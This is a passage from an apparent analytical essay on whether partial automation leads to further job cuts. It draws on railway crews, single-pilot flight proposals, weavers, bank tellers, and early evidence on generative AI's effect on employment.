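In 1963 Congress prevented a national strike by sending the dispute to compulsory arbitration. The arbitrators allowed railways to cut about 90 per cent of firemen's jobs on freight and yard locomotives, but protected men with long service. The two sides agreed in 1972 to phase out most of the remaining jobs as people left.

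At the rear of a freight train, a conductor and a brakeman rode in a caboose, a small car from which they watched for overheated axles and checked the pressure in the air brakes. Trackside detectors took over much of the watching. In the 1980s railways began fitting the last car with a device that measured the brake pressure and radioed it to the locomotive. A national agreement in 1982 let each railway negotiate the removal of its cabooses, with arbitration if the talks failed. The conductor moved to the locomotive, and later agreements removed most of the brakemen. Crews that once had five people now usually had two.

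The current dispute is about the conductor. By the end of 2020 American railways had installed systems on their busiest main lines that can stop a train before it passes a red signal or goes too fast. Railway companies argue that the conductor could therefore travel by road and help several trains when they need it. There would then be fewer conductors than trains, instead of one on each.

Unions often point to the 2013 disaster at Lac-Mégantic in Quebec, where an unattended oil train rolled into the town and killed 47 people. The train had a one-person crew. But Canadian investigators could not conclude that a second person would have prevented the accident.

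The Federal Railroad Administration has changed its position on crew size without better accident data. In 2016 it proposed requiring two people on most trains, while admitting that it had no reliable statistics on whether one-person crews were more or less safe. It dropped the proposal in 2019, partly for that reason. In April 2024 it issued a rule requiring two people on most trains, with exceptions for some small railways and a procedure for approving other exceptions. The rule took effect that June, and railway companies challenged it in a federal appeals court.

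### Could one pilot fly an airliner?

European rules require two pilots on commercial flights in any jet, and in other aircraft with more than nine passenger seats. Manufacturers have proposed letting one pilot fly alone during the cruise while the other sleeps. Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) studied the idea for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*. They report that manufacturers see it as a step towards more autonomous flight, which could eventually mean one pilot for the whole journey.

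Airlines would save first on long-haul flights, where they carry extra pilots so that the crew can rest in turns. If one pilot can fly alone while the other sleeps, a flight that now needs three pilots may need only two. The 1981 Task Force approved two-person crews on long flights only if airlines provided relief crews for flights longer than about eight hours. The proposal would remove that protection.

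Pilots in Europe can already nap in their seats for up to 45 minutes while a colleague flies. Under the new proposal, one pilot would be alone for 120 to 150 minutes at a time. Rutten and colleagues drew on experiments in Airbus A320 and A350 simulators. When a problem ended the rest period early, crews found it hard to work as a team again, partly because the sleeping pilot had missed so much. Many crews also struggled to follow the rule that a pilot who has just woken should wait before taking part. The experiments showed no effect of grogginess on how well crews handled these interruptions, but earlier research suggests grogginess can last up to 35 minutes.

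EASA concluded in 2025 that, with present cockpits, nobody could sufficiently demonstrate that this arrangement was as safe as having two pilots on duty. Its main concerns were detecting an incapacitated pilot, fatigue, grogginess after sleep, the loss of cross-checking, and toilet breaks for the lone pilot. The researchers could not judge how well some of the systems meant to solve these problems would work, because the manufacturers had not given them the details.

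The Task Force accepted the smaller crew in 1981 because it found no clear difference in safety, whereas EASA in 2025 would not proceed without evidence that a smaller crew was equally safe. One reason for the difference is that two-person jets had already made more than 19 million departures in the United States by 1981. No airline has a comparable record with one pilot on duty, and airlines cannot build such a record in Europe while the rules forbid those flights.

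EASA will now focus on new cockpit technology for flights with two pilots, including systems that monitor whether a pilot is alert. It says any later move to smaller crews would depend on experience with that technology in normal flights. It is also writing rules for AI. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) describes a system that helps crews compare options during a flight and leaves the decision to the pilot. But EASA's plans for AI now extend to operations in which the human user is remote or absent.

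Manufacturers have not given up on single-pilot flights. According to Freeze, the chief executive of Airbus said in 2021 that its A350 freighter could be a "candidate" for them. In 2018, the US House of Representatives passed a measure to fund research on cargo aircraft with one pilot or a remote pilot, but Congress removed it after ALPA's members sent more than 5,000 messages in two days. Starting with cargo fits the first premise of the ratchet argument, since an accident would endanger fewer people on board.

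Pilots' unions oppose any reduction. ALPA's *The Dangers of Single-Pilot Operations* (2019) cites simulator studies by NASA and the FAA in which a lone pilot had much more work when something went wrong. When the other pilot was resting, crews often delayed checklists until that pilot returned. ALPA has an interest in keeping pilots' jobs, but the European study raised some of the same concerns.

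In December 2026 the International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF) joined the pilots' campaign, as its *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight* announced. The slogan in ITF's *Safety Starts With 2*, "Today the cockpit. Tomorrow the cabin, the ramp, the tower", is a kind of ratchet claim, that cutting pilots would lead to cuts among other workers. It offers no evidence that earlier cockpit cuts had that effect.

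### Did each cut make the next one easier?

Removing the third person from some aircraft made it easier to remove the third person from others. The FAA approved the DC-9-80 partly by comparing its workload with that of an earlier two-person DC-9, and the Task Force relied on the existing safety record of two-person jets. McLucas and colleagues also noticed that pilots used to three-person crews, unlike those used to two, tended to doubt that two people were as safe. In 1974, DC-9 pilots led the ALPA board in overturning a decision that a longer DC-9 needed three people, but the same board demanded three on all types certified from 1975 onwards.

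Crew cuts depended more on what other airlines had done than on an airline's own earlier cuts. United could cite Aloha's safe flights without having made any cuts itself, and competition from airlines with smaller crews put pressure on United's pilots. An airline that had always used three-person crews could order a two-person 767 as easily as one that had long flown two-person DC-9s, unless its union objected.

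There is much less evidence that removing one post made it easier to remove the next. Cutting the flight engineer may have made the second pilot harder to remove, because the two pilots are now each other's only backup. If each pilot independently has a one-in-a-million chance of becoming incapacitated on a flight, the chance of having nobody to fly is one in a trillion with two pilots and one in a million with one. Going from three pilots to two also raises the risk a millionfold, but only to one in a trillion. With one pilot at the controls, a second pilot resting on board would reduce the danger, but only if something woke that pilot in time.

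The new cockpit technology could link partial automation more strongly to crew cuts. If systems that monitor pilots work well for years with two people on board, manufacturers will have evidence for flying with smaller crews, which they lack now. An airline that never used those systems could probably benefit from the same evidence, so this too would affect the whole industry.

Crew cuts on airliners have mostly lasted, but regulators can reverse them. In September 2026 the FAA withdrew exemptions that had let one pilot fly certain Cessna Citation business jets, after fatal accidents and widespread breaches of the conditions (*FAA verwirft Sonderregelung für Citation-Jets*, 2026). The exemptions had lasted 40 years and covered about 1,250 aircraft (Comoglio, *FAA Rescinds Single-Pilot Exemption for Cessna Citation 500*, 2026). Operators can comply by adding a second pilot, because the jets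 already have a seat for one. Adding a second pilot would be much harder on an airliner designed with controls for only one.

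## Why did weavers and bank tellers multiply before they declined?

The number of telephone operators kept growing for a decade after dialling arrived. The numbers of nineteenth-century power-loom weavers and American bank tellers grew alongside their machines for much longer. Bessen (2015), in *Toil and Technology*, uses both occupations to argue that technology mostly moves people into different work instead of replacing them. But both later shrank, so they could also be examples of a slow ratchet effect.

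### Weavers and the power loom

The power loom did replace hand-loom weavers. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024) describe how several hundred thousand of these skilled workers lost their work to a smaller number of lower-paid power-loom workers. Hand-loom weavers' real wages more than halved between 1806 and 1820.

Power-loom weavers were a new occupation, so their number had to rise from zero as factories took work from hand looms. More surprisingly, factories kept hiring weavers for decades while each yard of cloth needed less and less of their time.

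Weaving means repeatedly passing a crosswise thread (the weft) between lengthwise threads (the warp). The power loom raised and lowered the warp, threw the shuttle that carried the weft, and pressed each new thread into place. The weaver replaced empty bobbins, mended broken threads and watched for faults. *More Machines or Better Machines?* (Bessen 2008) uses mill records and engineering estimates to measure output in American cotton weaving. The last column below is calculated from the two before it.

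| Year | Looms per weaver | Yards per loom per hour | Weaver's time per yard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1810 (hand loom) | 1 | 1.5 | 40 minutes |
| 1835 | 1.8 | 3.9 | 8.4 minutes |
| 1855 | 3.4 | 3.8 | 4.6 minutes |
| 1879 (steam-powered mills) | 6.0 | 4.1 | 2.4 minutes |
| 1901 | 7.3 | 5.1 | 1.6 minutes |

The time per yard fell by 96 per cent according to the table, and by 98 per cent according to Bessen's 2015 article. The two figures are compatible because the table covers only coarse cloth and leaves out preparing the warp, which hand-loom weavers also did.

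A hand loom stopped when the weaver did, so each loom needed its own weaver. A power loom could run for minutes without attention, so one weaver could look after several. The number of looms per weaver then depended on skill as well as machinery. At one mill in Lowell, Massachusetts, the time per yard nearly halved between 1835 and 1855, even though the mill used the same looms.

Much of the change began in 1842, when Lowell's mills gave each weaver three looms instead of two during a slump. The weavers couldn't keep up, so the mills slowed the looms by about 15 per cent and took about a year and a half to restore full speed. Some historians see the extra loom as a way of forcing weavers to work harder, and the mills did cut the piece rate by 28 per cent within a year. Bessen replies that extra effort should have raised output at once, when the piece rate was highest, but output per loom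 recovered only later, after the weavers had learned to anticipate trouble. By this account, inventions contributed at most 0.3 percentage points of the 2.9 per cent annual growth in output per weaver between 1835 and 1855.

Weaving also offers a small example of dependence. If the weft broke or ran out, an early power loom kept running, and the weaver had to wind it back. Bessen assumes that the loom ran on for about four seconds for every loom in the weaver's care, so a weaver with two looms would waste eight seconds of weaving and a weaver with six would waste 24. The weft fork, which stopped the loom automatically, was therefore worth more to a mill that had already given each weaver more looms. But the incentive can't have been overwhelming, because most water-powered American mills apparently still lacked the device in the 1870s, when their weavers tended about five looms each.

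Not every employer with power looms gave its weavers more of them to tend. Chest of Books' *Cotton Mill Efficiency And Machinery* reproduces an early twentieth-century comparison of 31 kinds of cloth, in which English weavers tended between two and four looms. American weavers produced much more per hour on 29 of the 31 because they tended more looms. English weavers tended fewer partly because British unions resisted increasing the number of looms per weaver.

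American mills needed more weavers because consumption of cloth grew faster than output per hour. During the nineteenth century, consumption of cotton cloth rose 100-fold while output per hour in the cotton industry rose nearly 30-fold, which implies more than three times as many hours of work. Some of the new factory jobs replaced weaving that families had done at home, but most of the extra cloth met new demand. Weavers' wages also rose sharply compared with other workers' late in the century, as the skill of running several looms became more valuable.

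### How a market fills up

Bessen explains the rise and fall of employment by dropping the earlier headcount formula's assumption that customers always respond to a price cut in the same way. People have many uses for cloth and value some more than others. They will buy cloth for a first set of clothes even at a high price, but for curtains only when it is cheap. If F(p) is the share of these uses that are worth less than the price p, customers buy cloth for the rest, so demand is a fraction 1 − F(p) of the most they could ever want.

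Suppose the uses of cloth are spread evenly in value from nothing to $1 a yard, and customers would take 8,000 yards a day if it were free. Each worker earns $8 a day, and labour is the only cost. The table shows what happens when output per worker doubles three times.

| Yards per worker per day | Price per yard | Yards sold per day | Workers | Elasticity of demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80 cents | 1,600 | 160 | 4 |
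| 20 | 40 cents | 4,800 | 240 | 0.67 |
| 40 | 20 cents | 6,400 | 160 | 0.25 |
| 80 | 10 cents | 7,200 | 90 | 0.11 |

The first doubling adds 80 jobs, the second removes 80 and the third removes another 70, even though the machines improve by the same proportion each time. At 80 cents, cloth is still too expensive for most uses, so a price cut brings in many new sales. At 20 cents, customers already have 80 per cent of the cloth they could want, so even making it free would raise sales by only a quarter.

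With this even spread of uses, the elasticity at price p is p/(b − p), where b is the value of the best use. The elasticity falls below 1 once the price drops below b/2, here 50 cents, and employment peaks at that point. Bessen proves that several other common spreads of values also give an elasticity above 1 at high prices and below 1 at low ones.

Bessen fitted the model to long records of American cotton, steel and car production. The estimated elasticity for cotton cloth fell from 2.13 in 1810 to 0.02 in 1995. At an elasticity of 2.13, a small rise in productivity increases employment by a slightly larger percentage, while at 0.02 it reduces employment by almost the same percentage. The estimate also fell for steel, from 3.49 in 1860 to 0.16 in 1982, and for cars, from 6.77 in 1910 to 0.15 in 2007.

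The model fits the records very closely, but this is only limited evidence for the model. Bessen (2017) reports in *Automation and Jobs* that simpler equations using the calendar year instead of productivity gave nearly the same predictions for textiles. Anything else that changed steadily over two centuries could therefore have produced a similar fit.

Bessen also tested whether computers eliminate more jobs in manufacturing, as they should if demand for manufactured goods is closer to being satisfied than demand for other goods and services. Between 1984 and 2007, computer use was associated with job losses of about 3 per cent a year in manufacturing and gains of about 1 per cent a year elsewhere. When Bessen compared each industry only with itself over time, computer use was associated with job losses in both groups, but the losses in manufacturing were still significantly larger.

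American cotton and synthetic textile mills employed 350,000 production workers in 1950, 120,000 in 1995 and 16,000 in 2011, though many of these were not weavers. Bessen attributes 71 per cent of the total loss to productivity, which had begun to grow faster than demand. After 1995 that share was only 35 per cent, mainly because foreign clothes makers were taking business from the American firms that had bought the mills' cloth. So the last jobs in an industry can disappear for reasons that have little to do with the machines that removed the earlier ones.

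### Tellers and cash machines

American banks began installing cash machines in the 1970s and added them rapidly from the mid-1990s. The machines took over two of a teller's most common tasks, handing out cash and accepting deposits.

| Year | Tellers | Cash machines |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | just under 300,000 | almost none |
| 1985 | 500,000 | 60,000 |
| 2002 | 527,000 | 352,000 |
| 2010 | about 600,000 | about 400,000 |
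| 2025 | 339,200 | – |

The teller figures for 1970 and 2010 come from Ford School's *Automated Teller Machine (ATM)*, those for 1985 and 2002 from Econlife's *Creative destruction from ATMs* (2015), and the latest from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Tellers*. These sources may count tellers slightly differently, so only the large changes are meaningful.

Most of the growth in teller jobs came before cash machines were common. Banks added about 200,000 tellers between 1970 and 1985. Over the next 17 years, the number of cash machines rose almost sixfold, while the number of tellers rose by only 27,000, or 5 per cent, much less than the population grew. Cash machines didn't eliminate tellers, but these figures are little evidence that they created more teller jobs.

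According to Bessen, tellers survived because cash machines made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them. The average urban branch went from 20 tellers in 1988 to 13 in 2004, while the number of urban branches rose by 43 per cent. On these figures, 100 branches with 2,000 tellers became 143 branches with about 1,860, so the new branches made up for most of the lost jobs but not all of them.

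The figure of 20 tellers is doubtful, too. *Recent Trends in the Number and Size of Bank Branches* (Hannan and Hanweck, 2008) gives the same numbers for the same years, but for all employees in a commercial bank's branch. If Bessen's figures come from the same source, they include managers and loan officers, and we can't tell how many tellers the machines replaced.

Bessen also argues that tellers became more valuable as salespeople who knew their customers. This would be a focus effect, but it seems to have been modest. The Bureau of Labor Statistics still describes the job as processing routine transactions, and says tellers refer customers to someone else when they want other products. Tellers' median pay in 2025 was $43,030, compared with $50,980 for all workers.

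### Why did banks open more branches?

Deregulation also gave banks a reason to expand. For much of the twentieth century, American states limited where a bank could open branches. Jayaratne and Strahan report in *The Benefits of Branching Deregulation* that only 14 states allowed banks to open branches statewide in 1975, but by 1990 all except three did. A federal law then removed most of the remaining limits on banking across state lines.

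Hannan and Hanweck compared more than 2,000 local markets between 1988 and 2004. When a state lifted its limits on branching, urban markets gained about 10 per cent more branches and rural ones about 5 per cent. In Illinois, which had unusually strict rules, the number of banking offices rose by 66 per cent between 1994 and 2006. Bessen, quoted in the Acton Institute's *ATMs, bank tellers, and the automation paradox*, accepts that deregulation was part of the reason.

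Much of the expansion was also a shift from savings associations to commercial banks. Commercial banks had 39 per cent more branches in 2006 than in 1988, but savings associations, which offer many of the same services, closed or sold many of theirs, so the two together had only 12 per cent more. The American population grew by 21 per cent between 1988 and 2005, which alone would have added about 14 per cent to the number of branches, by Hannan and Hanweck's estimate for urban markets.

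Cheaper branches can therefore explain little of the growth. Cash machines may still have mattered, because without them banks might have closed branches instead of opening them. Staff per branch fell most in the places where the number of branches grew fastest, as we would expect if smaller branches were cheaper to open. But Hannan and Hanweck do not claim that one caused the other. The safest conclusion is that cash machines allowed banks to staff a growing network with fewer people in each branch, while population, income and new laws caused much of the network's growth.

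### What changed after 2009?

The number of bank offices peaked at 99,550 in 2009, according to National Mortgage Professional's *Old School Still the Way to Go* (2015). By 2024 it had fallen to just over 76,000, according to regreport.info's *Deposit totals in each bank branch across nation summarized in latest survey* (2024). The number of tellers fell by more than 40 per cent between 2010 and 2025, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects it to fall another 13 per cent by 2035, to 294,500.

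The bureau blames online banking, especially depositing cheques by photographing them with a phone. A 2003 law, the Check 21 Act, helped make this possible. An essay quoted in Marcellus' *Why ATMs didn't kill bank teller jobs, but the iPhone did* argues that the cash machine did some of the teller's tasks inside the branch, while the phone removed the need to visit the branch. Its example is Bank of America, which went from 288,000 employees in 2010 to 204,000 in 2018. But those figures cover the whole bank, and the cuts followed a financial crisis, so phones can't explain all of them.

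Closed branches account for only about half of the fall in tellers. There were roughly six tellers for every bank office around 2010 and about 4.5 in the latest figures. Both ratios are slightly too high because they include tellers at credit unions but not credit union offices. If the ratio had stayed at six, the remaining offices would employ about 460,000 tellers instead of 339,200. Fewer branch visits probably explain some of the drop in tellers per office, and better machines may also have contributed.

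Low interest rates are another possible cause of the closures. Hannan and Hanweck found that when banks' return on their assets was 10 per cent higher, urban markets had about 3 per cent more branches. Interest rates fell sharply after 2008, so banks had less reason to collect deposits through expensive branches, regardless of how many customers switched to mobile banking.

The decline was slow enough that people kept citing tellers as a job that had survived automation. In 2015, the FDIC, the federal agency that insures bank deposits, reported in *Branch Banking Remains Prevalent Despite the Growth of Online and Mobile Banking* that the number of offices had fallen "just 4.8 percent" from its peak. Brookings' *Not all robots take your job, some become your co-worker* still presented tellers and branches as survivors in 2019, ten years after the number of offices peaked.

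### Was the later fall a ratchet?

Bessen's model explains the fall in weavers' jobs without a ratchet effect. In the model, the number of workers depends only on current productivity, wages and demand. A mill that had doubled its output three times would employ as many people as a new mill that bought the latest looms on its first day. The first doubling contributes to the later losses because it helps meet the demand for cloth, but this affects every mill that sells cloth, including those that never bought the early machines.

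The model has no persistence either, so if output per worker fell from 40 yards to 20, the industry would go back from 160 workers to 240. Actual mills did hire again after the Great Depression. Employment fell well below the model's predictions during the Depression, but in 1950 textile mills had slightly more production workers than the 336,000 the model predicts. The Depression cuts came from a lack of customers, though, so the recovery doesn't show that mills would have reversed cuts that followed automation.

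Banking fits the model less neatly. In the cloth example, demand weakens because customers already have most of what they want. Bank customers instead found a substitute for visiting the bank, so they wanted fewer visits at any price. Bessen's model leaves out new substitutes, which can end a long period of growth before the market is full.

The phone's effect on teller jobs may still have depended on the cash machine, because a phone cannot hand out banknotes. If customers had still needed a teller to get cash, paying in cheques by phone would have saved them only some visits. Cash machines had already removed one of the main reasons to go to a branch, so the phone could remove much of what was left. Similarly, automating a car park attendant's last task is worth much more once machines do the others.

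But if banking apps did rely on cash machines to replace tellers, a bank probably didn't need machines of its own. A new bank with no branches could offer an app and let its customers use other banks' machines. None of the studies described here compares banks that installed many machines early with similar banks that installed few, so we can't tell which cut more tellers once their customers had smartphones. The early installers might have cut more if they had used the money they saved to open more branches, because they would then have had more tellers to cut.

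The next round of automation looks more like a continuation of the first. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects improved cash machines to issue bank cards and detect forged notes, and video kiosks to let one teller serve customers at several branches. A quiet branch would then no longer need its own teller. The upgrade might cost less for a bank that already has a large network of cash machines than for one starting from nothing. If so, the second round would depend on the first in the strict sense, but the bureau's forecast doesn't include the costs needed to check this.

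## What have employers done since generative AI arrived?

A direct test of the ratchet claim would track employers through two rounds of AI adoption and compare them with similar employers that skipped the first. Few employers have had time for both rounds, because ChatGPT only came out in November 2022.

In the studies that come closest to testing the ratchet effect, researchers know which employers adopted AI and can follow their staff afterwards. These studies can show whether a first round of AI reduces headcount, but not whether it makes a second round more likely.

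### Did employers that adopted AI cut jobs?

The most detailed evidence comes from Denmark, where employers can hire and dismiss people cheaply and the government has monthly records of everyone's pay and hours. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed about 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024. They chose 11 occupations in which chatbots can do a lot, including accountants, office clerks, software developers and customer support specialists. They asked whether each person's employer encouraged chatbot use, supplied a chatbot or gave training, and linked the answers to official records up to December 2024. They then compared how employment had changed since ChatGPT's release at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use and at those that did not.

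Similar employers made different choices about whether to encourage chatbot use, which makes the comparison more convincing. Within an occupation, characteristics such as a firm's age, size and productivity explained only 1.3 per cent of the variation in that choice.

The chatbots did change people's work. Where employers combined encouragement, a company chatbot and training, 19 per cent of workers said they saved more than an hour a day. Most users (85 per cent) spent at least some of the time they saved on other tasks. About 17 per cent of users at workplaces with any chatbot initiative had taken on new tasks, compared with 8 per cent elsewhere. Roughly a third of the new AI-related tasks involved checking the AI's output or making sure people used it properly.

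But employment hardly changed. Humlum and Vestergaard can rule out a difference of more than 2 per cent in total hours between workplaces that encouraged chatbots and those that did not. Existing staff worked as much as before, and the rates of job creation and job loss did not change. Early-career workers' share of jobs in these occupations did fall, by about 0.6 percentage points from a base of about 8 per cent. Even on the most pessimistic reading of the estimates, the workplaces that encouraged chatbots account for less than a quarter of that fall.

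This result supports Amodei's hopeful view, at least for the first two years. Employers found other uses for the hours that chatbots freed, so premise 2 of the ratchet argument failed. But encouraging people to use a chatbot is a mild form of automation, and the records end before companies had AI agents that could finish long tasks alone. The result also comes only from comparing employers with one another. If firms without chatbots had stopped hiring because they expected to need fewer people soon, the two groups would look alike even though AI had reduced employment at both.

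Studies of other employers have found larger effects, but they disagree about the direction. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026) finds that large firms that adopted AI coding tools hired fewer entry-level software engineers and shifted their demand towards people with advanced degrees, more industry experience and knowledge of the firm. The applicants they turned away may have found jobs at smaller companies, so total employment may not have fallen. By contrast, Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, cite a study in which firms that adopted GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, hired more entry-level engineers.

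Lichtinger and Hosseini Maasoum found that American firms that adopted AI cut early-career hiring by 22 per cent from 2023, according to *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025). They identified these firms by looking for AI skills in job advertisements. Humlum and Vestergaard doubt that such advertisements reveal who uses chatbots, since a firm can give one to every employee without advertising for an AI specialist. The firms that do advertise may also be reorganising in other ways.

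Total headcount is a poor guide to whether employers are cutting particular roles. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) finds no large-scale fall in headcount up to 2025 at the big American companies in that share index, but notes that firms may be cutting some roles while hiring for others.

### Does it matter how much of the job AI takes?

Employers used AI for more than a decade before ChatGPT, so researchers have a longer record to study. *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market* (Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2025) uses online résumés to find the people who built AI applications at each firm between 2010 and 2023. It uses a language model to extract what the applications did, and matches these descriptions to the tasks of the firm's other employees.

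Firms that adopt AI tend to be larger and more productive to begin with, so simply comparing them with other firms would be misleading. Hampole and colleagues therefore used differences in where firms recruit. If a bank has always hired from a university that later starts producing many AI graduates, the bank can adopt AI more cheaply than a rival that hires elsewhere, for reasons unrelated to its need for clerks or analysts.

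They found that an occupation's share of a firm's employment depended on how exposed its tasks were to the firm's AI on average and on how concentrated that exposure was. When average exposure rose by one standard deviation, the occupation's share fell by about 14.5 per cent over five years. When the concentration of exposure in a few tasks rose by one standard deviation, the share rose by about 7.5 per cent. For example, software that files expense reports frees people to do more of their other tasks, while a customer service chatbot affects most of an agent's tasks.

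This is some of the best evidence for the focus effect, and it also suggests how the effect could wear off. Suppose AI takes over one of an analyst's ten tasks and then spreads to the other nine. At each step, average exposure rises and exposure becomes less concentrated, so the analyst loses the protection of having other work to do. But a firm could go through these steps simply because AI kept improving. Hampole and colleagues did not test whether automating the first task made the firm more likely to automate the second.

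Within firms, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 3 per cent relative to the least exposed, but firms that used more AI also grew faster, which slightly more than offset the decline. Very little of this evidence covers generative AI, which can do a much wider range of tasks than earlier systems.

### Why are young workers falling behind?

In the United States, the clearest change since ChatGPT's release has been among early-career workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) uses records from ADP, a company that runs the payroll for about one in six American workers. It treats occupations as more exposed the more of their tasks a language model could speed up, and compares employment in more and less exposed occupations. The August 2026 revision finds no widespread job losses. But in June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in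 highly exposed occupations was 19 per cent lower than it would have been had it kept pace with employment of people the same age in less exposed occupations. A year earlier, the gap was 15 per cent. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

The 19 per cent is a relative figure. Young people's employment fell by about 11 per cent in the exposed occupations and grew by about 10 per cent in the others (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). Roughly half of the gap therefore comes from growth in jobs that AI affects less.

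Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that the gap comes mainly from employers hiring fewer young people, not from more of them leaving or losing their jobs. Slower hiring can produce a gap of this size quickly. Almost everyone who was between 22 and 25 in November 2022 had passed 25 by June 2026, so nearly everyone in that age group had entered it since. If employers hired a fifth fewer of these new entrants, employment in the group would end up about a fifth lower without any dismissals.

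The gap is largest in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them. Employment is flat or rising in occupations where they mostly use it to help with their own work. We would expect this pattern if AI were the cause, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues stress that their results are descriptive. The gap shrinks when they account for education, and it is larger in their payroll sample than in national surveys. Some of the divergence also began before generative AI was in wide use. Their estimates depend more on the method when they allow for changes in each firm's overall hiring, which matters here because the ratchet claim is about individual employers.

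Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) describes work by Tucker, who found in government records that early-career hiring fell in AI-exposed industries immediately after ChatGPT's release, but that some of these trends may have started earlier.

Meng and Chen checked whether something similar had happened before. They measured how much employment in exposed industries had fallen among people aged 22 to 24, relative to other industries and to people aged 35 to 44. The relative fall was about 16 per cent by the end of 2025, compared with about 15 per cent during and after the 2001 recession and about 18 per cent during and after the 2008–09 recession. So young people in these industries seem to do badly in downturns even without generative AI.

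Older workers in exposed industries lost jobs in the earlier downturns, but this time their employment seems to have held up. Meng and Chen's result depends on the data and how they are weighted. In a national household survey, they found a relative fall of about 12 per cent. When they gave each combination of occupation, state and month equal weight, the fall shrank to 2 per cent and was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero.

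### Interest rates, over-hiring and expectations

American interest rates rose steeply in 2022 and 2023, just as generative AI arrived, and higher rates can also reduce hiring without causing layoffs. Suppose a firm spends $30,000 training a new graduate, who then brings in $11,000 more than they cost in each of the next three years. Those gains are worth about $31,700 today at an interest rate of 2 per cent, so the firm hires, but only about $28,300 at 8 per cent, so it doesn't. It keeps last year's trainees at either rate, because it has already paid to train them.

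Suppose instead that interest rates stay at 2 per cent, but the firm expects software to do the work after two years. The gains are then worth only about $21,400, so the firm again stops hiring graduates and keeps the trainees it has, even if it owns no AI. Expectations of AI and high interest rates therefore have the same effect on employment figures, with fewer young recruits and little change for everyone else.

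Brynjolfsson and colleagues have some evidence against interest rates as the main cause. The gap kept widening long after rates peaked, and it remains when they control for how strongly rate rises affect each occupation. Technology companies correcting their over-hiring during the pandemic does not fully explain the gap either. It remains when they exclude technology firms and computer occupations, and by November 2022 young workers in exposed jobs had already returned to roughly their pre-pandemic position relative to others.

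Employers' expectations about AI are harder to rule out, and they could reconcile the American and Danish results. Humlum and Vestergaard suggest that hiring freezes in anticipation of AI might explain why early-career jobs declined in Denmark, but no more at firms that had adopted AI than at other firms. They also mention the wider economy as a possible cause, but have no direct evidence for either explanation. Surveying employers about what they expect AI to do, and then tracking their hiring, could help separate the two.

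If employers are cutting jobs because of what they expect AI to do, the cuts can come before any automation. In the ratchet argument, partial automation comes first and leads to the cuts.

### Translators

Translators have already been through several rounds of automation. Software first stored their earlier work so that they could reuse repeated sentences. Agencies then began running texts through machine translation and paying translators to correct the output, usually at a lower rate per word. The industry calls this work post-editing. Language models can now both draft and revise a translation, leaving a person to skim the result or do nothing.

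The table uses invented but plausible figures for an agency that handles 100,000 words a day.

| What the translator does | Words per day | Rate per word | Daily pay | Translators needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translates from scratch | 2,500 | 12 cents | $300 | 40 |
| Corrects a machine draft | 5,000 | 5 cents | $250 | 20 |
| Skims a finished text | 20,000 | 1 cent | $200 | 5 |

Each translator processes more words at every stage but earns less, because the rate per word falls faster than speed rises. To keep all 40 translators busy, the agency would need twice as many words at the second stage and eight times as many at the third. Most of its translators are probably freelancers, so it can send them less work without announcing layoffs.

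Post-editing could also produce dependence. Every correction gives the agency a record of what the machine got wrong in its clients' vocabulary, and the agency could use these records to build a system that needs less correction. A rival that had stayed with human translation would have plenty of good translations but no such records. This advantage matters less now that anyone can rent a general language model that translates well.

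The published evidence covers demand better than pay. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites research in which demand for freelance work that AI can replace, such as writing and translation, fell sharply after ChatGPT's release. Machine translation had been free online for years by then, so the fall in demand for translation looks like a later round that followed an improvement in the technology. It does not show how far rates fell for the remaining work, or how many translators left the work. By 2025 the decline may have slowed, at least on the freelance marketplace Upwork. Chin and colleagues list the 15 categories whose share of Upwork's job postings fell most between early 2025 and early 2026. Translation is not among them, although it may have been too small by then to lose much.

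AI creates some new work that displaced freelancers could look for. Chin and colleagues found that freelancers on AI-related hourly contracts worked about 41 per cent more hours in the first 90 days than those on other contracts in the same category, at hourly rates only about 1.5 per cent higher. Postings for video and animation work, which people rarely do in ChatGPT, also grew by about a third relative to the rest of the marketplace between early 2023 and late 2025.

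Some of the new work may not last. Between 2023 and 2025, tasks involving AI-generated text fell as a share of AI-related postings. Building chatbots and machine-learning models also fell, from 21.8 to 17.8 per cent. Part of the decline came from the growth of other uses for AI, since a share can fall while the number of postings rises. But a writer who had switched from writing articles to editing AI-generated ones might have to switch again.

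### Customer-service agents

Many call centres first used AI to suggest replies to customers' messages, which agents could edit or ignore. Chin and colleagues cite a study of customer support in which this kind of help raised productivity, especially among less experienced agents. Companies then let AI answer simple questions by itself and pass the rest to people. In the most automated setups, AI handles whole cases, including refunds and booking changes, and people deal only with exceptions.

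Companies often describe their progress by the share of enquiries that AI handles, which can be a misleading guide to job losses. Suppose that out of every 100 enquiries, 60 are simple and take an agent three minutes each, while the other 40 take 12 minutes. A bot that handles all the simple ones deals with 60 per cent of enquiries but saves only 27 per cent of the agents' time. If it later handles half of the difficult ones too, it deals with just 20 more enquiries but saves another 36 per cent of the original time. A centre that began with 100 agents would need 73 after the first step and 36 after the second, so a modest first cut does not mean that the next will be small.

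When call-centre agents edit the AI's suggestions, their edits show the company which answers the AI gets wrong, much as translators' corrections do. This can also help the company prepare for later stages of automation. But a supplier that serves hundreds of call centres can learn the same things from all of them and sell the result to a newcomer.

Headcounts have so far changed mainly among young workers. SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, shows from the ADP payroll records that employment of early-career customer service representatives has fallen since ChatGPT's release, while employment of older workers has held steady or grown. We would expect this pattern if AI mainly takes the simple enquiries, because new agents learn on them. In Denmark, early-career jobs in customer support also declined, but no more at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at others.

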